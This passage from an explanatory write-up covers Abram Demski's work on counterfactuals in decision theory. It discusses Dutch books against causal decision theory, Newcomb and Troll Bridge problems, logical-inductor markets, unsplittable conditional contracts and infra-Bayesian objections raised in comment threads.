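His first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses the Death in Damascus problem. An agent can stay in the city or run, and Death waits wherever he predicted the agent would go. A CDT agent picks each option with probability 50%, and while choosing, it thinks either option gives it a 50% chance of survival. It can add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives, which looks worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once it has acted, it goes back to its conditional expectations and sees no chance of survival, so it will accept 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 cancel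 out, and the agent has lost 0.5.

Appel objected that adding bets can change the decision. He assigned payoffs to the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. It gets 0 for going left and −10 for going right, and loses another 1,000 if a ray strikes. Its conditional expectation for going right is about −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is −10. To exploit the gap, a bookmaker might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray strikes. But with this bet, going right is worth +1 and becomes the best choice. Going right is then no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, so the gap disappears.

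Demski replied that the bookmaker can make the bets too small to affect the choice. He later worked out a more general version, in which the agent buys a bet before it decides and sells it back while deciding. In his repeated Newcomb problem, for example, the small box contains $1. The big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the agent reasons physically, so it believes that the contents of the boxes are already fixed and its choice can't change them. It thinks it is 50% likely to take one box, so it also thinks the big box is 50% likely to be full. Its counterfactual expectations are $5 for the big box alone and $6 for both, while its conditional expectations are $10 for the big box alone and $1 for both. Suppose it also expects to learn something worth $1 by taking one box. Its counterfactual expectations are then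 equal, so it is torn between the two choices.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet for $1. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays its winnings minus $5. If it takes both, the bet pays nothing.
2. The agent values this bet with its ordinary probabilities, at 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, and buys it.
3. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents.
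4. When the agent considers taking one box, it counterfactually expects $5, so the bet looks worth $5 − $5 = 0. When it considers taking both, the bet is worth nothing. Either way, it prefers the 50 cents.
5. The agent has paid $1 and got back 50 cents, whichever boxes it takes.

The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two expectations and the probability of the action, which must be above zero. If the agent thought it had one chance in a million of taking one box, the bet would be worth only $0.000005 to it, and the bookmaker could win less than that. If the agent is certain it will take both boxes, the bookmaker can't win anything from it, whatever it believes about taking one. The argument also assumes that the agent learns nothing between the two offers and doesn't expect buying the bet to influence its choice.

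The argument also depends on where the positive probability comes from. One reader considered an agent that intends to take both boxes and takes one only when random exploration forces it to. The agent sells the bet as part of its intended choice, in which case the bet is worthless. When exploration makes it take one box, it still holds the bet and collects. Demski answered that CDT is a standard for judging what any agent should do, and that CDT still recommends the losing trades. The argument therefore still works as a criticism of CDT's advice, but the exploring agent is no longer certain to lose.

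Others have made related arguments against CDT in its usual, physical sense. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend the example to a Dutch book over time. Eisenstat favoured something like the permissive theory for a while but eventually accepted Demski's argument.

### What the permissive theory fails to learn

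One might hope that an agent that reasons physically would learn better by playing the Newcomb game many times. Suppose its beliefs come from a logical inductor in which traders who bet on physical reasoning hold most of the money. Another trader bets on a logical connection between the choice and the prediction, so it values taking one box at $10 and taking both at $1, however likely each choice is.

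| Chance of taking one box | Physical: one box | Physical: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| ½ | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

If the market can predict the agent's choice, both sides agree about the action the agent takes and disagree only about the action it doesn't take, so the agent learns little from the round. When the choice is uncertain, the logical trader is right about whichever action the agent takes, so it will probably make money.

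In the permissive theory, a counterfactual about an action the agent didn't take still has a price. Suppose the logical trader buys a share in the value of taking one box at $5 and sells a share in the value of taking both at $6. The agent takes one box and wins $10, so the first share rises to $10 and the trader gains $5. The physical traders now know that the big box was full, so they think taking both would have paid $11. The second share rises from $6 to $11, and the logical trader loses the $5 it gained. If the agent had taken both boxes, the trader would have gained $5 on the second share and lost $5 on the first.

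If the market has the right probability for the agent's choice, the physical price of each share is already the average of the two values it can move to, so no other mix of the two shares does better on average. Nobody observes what the untaken action would have paid, so the belief in $11 can last forever.

Demski had not proved that the physical traders stay in control. A commenter thought the price of the untaken action might not move, in which case the logical trader would keep its winnings. Demski answered that the price settles where purchases and sales balance, and that the physical traders dominate this market. He had tried and failed to show that the physical traders would lose their money, and he said it would be great if the commenter was right.

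Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's refusal to learn. He argued that the agent might suspect that the predictor fills the big box when the agent takes one box as an experiment, but would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. An agent that takes one box only to experiment can never test this suspicion. Demski agreed that learning is impossible in such a world, but he did not think this justified a method that also fails to learn in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

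Demski suggests that a person could provide another source of evidence by telling an agent when its expectations about an untaken action look badly wrong. But the person couldn't comment on every alternative to every decision, and people are not very good at putting numbers on outcomes.

### Agreement in practice but not under every supposition

The Dutch book argument seems to lead back to EDT, and so to an agent that refuses to cross. Demski avoids this with a weaker requirement than EDT's. He wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in real situations, but they can differ under a supposition. The bookmaker can exploit only a gap between expectations that the agent actually has, whereas the Löbian proof requires the two expectations to agree even under the supposition that PA proves X.

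He calls this restrictive counterfactual decision theory. It keeps separate counterfactuals but constrains them so that the two kinds of expectation grow closer as the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not make the two expectations equal at every moment, or let a proof of "if B, then A" determine what would happen if B were true.

The agent's curiosity is supposed to make the expectations agree. If they kept disagreeing about some action, the agent would have a reason to try it, because finding out which was right could improve many later decisions. Demski claims that an agent that cares enough about the future would keep trying the action until the expectations agreed. This assumes that the agent doesn't fear a trap.

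One approach is to find more axioms that lead to the right lesson in the Newcomb game without bringing back the failure at the bridge, but Demski had no candidates. His other idea is conditional bets, which are void if the agent doesn't take the action being bet on. In the Newcomb example, whichever action the agent took, the logical trader would win $5 on that action and get a refund on the other. The physical traders would gradually lose their money.

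Ordinary conditional bets don't solve Troll Bridge, because a proof can change their price directly. Suppose the agent is 50% likely to cross, and a contract that pays $1 if the bridge holds, with a refund if the agent stays, costs 90 cents. A trader can build this contract from two parts:

- a share that pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, at 45 cents;
- 0.9 of a share that pays $1 if the agent stays, also at 45 cents.

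If PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the first part can never pay. A trader can sell it for a sure profit until its price reaches zero. The market's conditional probability that the bridge holds is then zero too, and the Löbian argument works as before.

Demski proposes a contract that nobody can split into parts. A trader that believes the proof can still sell the whole contract for 90 cents, but it has to return the money if the agent stays. The trader profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, and it loses 10 cents if the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The proof alone therefore doesn't force the price down, but actual explosions would.

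This breaks the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B) / P(B). Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition because it is undefined when P(B) is zero, but as far as Demski knows they still accept it otherwise. He would give it up even when P(B) is above zero, which he calls a radical step. In the comments he admits that the contract nobody can split "sounds like a huge hack".

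The agent would probably need a chicken rule again, since a contract that always ends in a refund gives no useful information about an action. Demski doesn't think this would bring the problem back. If the agent crosses, either the chicken rule made it cross or the contracts favoured crossing, and the argument can't rule out the second possibility.

All of this is still a plan. Demski says in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he has not concretely constructed any way out. He does not give a set of axioms that meets his conditions, prove that the expectations converge, or show that a working market could trade the special contracts.

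### Acting against a proof

Demski's agent would cross even if it had proved that crossing gives −10, and Chantiel worried about how it would behave in other problems. Demski replied that counterfactuals have to match what happens when the agent acts, not what it can prove. In Troll Bridge, the agent never finds such a proof.

But some bridges really are about to collapse. Suppose an agent proves from the design of an ordinary bridge that the bridge cannot bear the agent's weight. Demski's constraints allow the agent to keep expecting a safe crossing until it tries to cross. Its two expectations would then actually differ, not only under a supposition, so the agent would also be open to the Dutch book.

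Demski's partial answer is that a market could learn from experience that "if B, then A" is usually a good reason to bet on A given B. It could keep an exception for the troll's bridge if crossing never turned out badly there. The agent would then stay off most bridges it had proved unsafe. However, the agent might learn to trust proofs before it reached the troll. If PA could verify that the agent would trust a proof about this bridge too, the Löbian argument would apply again, and the agent would never make the crossings from which it could learn the exception.

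### A troll that tests the counterfactuals

A commenter argued that separating counterfactuals from PA doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the agent's counterfactuals come from another system, L, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and L is inconsistent. If L is similar enough to PA, the original derivation works inside L, as it did for agents with stronger axioms, and the agent doesn't cross.

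To escape, L must lack some rule that PA has. The commenter thought that if anyone could identify such a rule, the agent could use a single logic without that rule and would not need separate counterfactuals.

Demski agreed that the argument works for a system like PA, but he intends the rules for counterfactuals to be very weak. Even so, he considered the worry serious, because a system that starts without logic may learn some. His example was a logical inductor with no theorem prover, which seems to have no Troll Bridge problem at first but would get one if it came to believe strongly in something like PA.

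The same failure could happen in Demski's own proposal if the wrong traders started with most of the money. He told the commenter that he was only making his definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing, not ruling out the failure. This is progress by his first test for a genuine Troll Bridge problem, because whether the agent fails now depends on what it believed at the start. But an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs and refuses to cross would still count as rational, and Demski had no proposal for excluding it.

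The commenter then argued that if nobody can find a bad inference in the Troll Bridge argument, a method that learns to make good inferences should learn to accept it. Demski thought the step from "crossing and surviving are not both true" to "if I crossed, I would not survive" was a bad inference. The commenter replied that the version inside L uses counterfactual conditionals from the start, so it never takes that step. This reply is a good one for any L that obeys the usual laws of implication. Demski would have to supply the missing axioms to show that a weaker L could still guide an agent sensibly.

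Demski hopes that a theorem about learning will provide a more general safeguard. At the bridge, the agent never collects the evidence that would correct it. A theorem guaranteeing that an agent always collects such evidence when it is safe would rule out a range of similar failures, whatever the troll tests. The commenter doubted that such theorems prove much, because any method that depends on starting beliefs is optimal by the standard of those beliefs. Demski thought this objection applied only to weak results. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that never does much worse than any computable method of prediction.

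### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy approaches these problems through infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In favourable conditions, if one of an agent's partial hypotheses is true, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can. Demski had written that solving Troll Bridge meaningfully requires respect for logic, which infra-Bayesian agents lack. Kosoy asked him for a simple case in which that lack would make such an agent fail.

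Demski answered that he had no such case and was not claiming that one existed. But he couldn't see how to state an interesting version of the problem for an agent that does not respect logic, since he considers a troll that punishes exploration merely unfair.

He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge. But this would not reveal what was wrong with the Löbian argument. If a very capable learner came to reason logically inside its hypotheses, one could still ask how that reasoning avoided the argument. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would result.

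Kosoy also questioned the use of betting arguments, asking why it should matter that a losing series of bets exists if nobody in the agent's world can offer it. She would derive the rules of belief from what helps an agent reach its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but he valued betting arguments because they keep leading to rules that seem right for other reasons. The objection applies directly to his proposal, since his main argument for making the two kinds of expectation agree relies on a bookmaker the agent may never meet.

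### The state of the proposal

Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from the mathematics, when he published the proposal in 2021. He soon said that he should have put this more modestly, though he remained fairly confident that some version would work. Even a complete theory of this kind would not cover problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

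Two readers later asked in the comments how the work was going, but the discussion contains no answer. Another reader offered to write up a theory that seemed to have much of what Demski wanted. Its counterfactuals would agree with its conditional expectations unless the environment treated exploration differently from deliberate choice. Its agent would cross the troll's bridge and cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reader had not fully formalised the theory, which did not explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals from experience.
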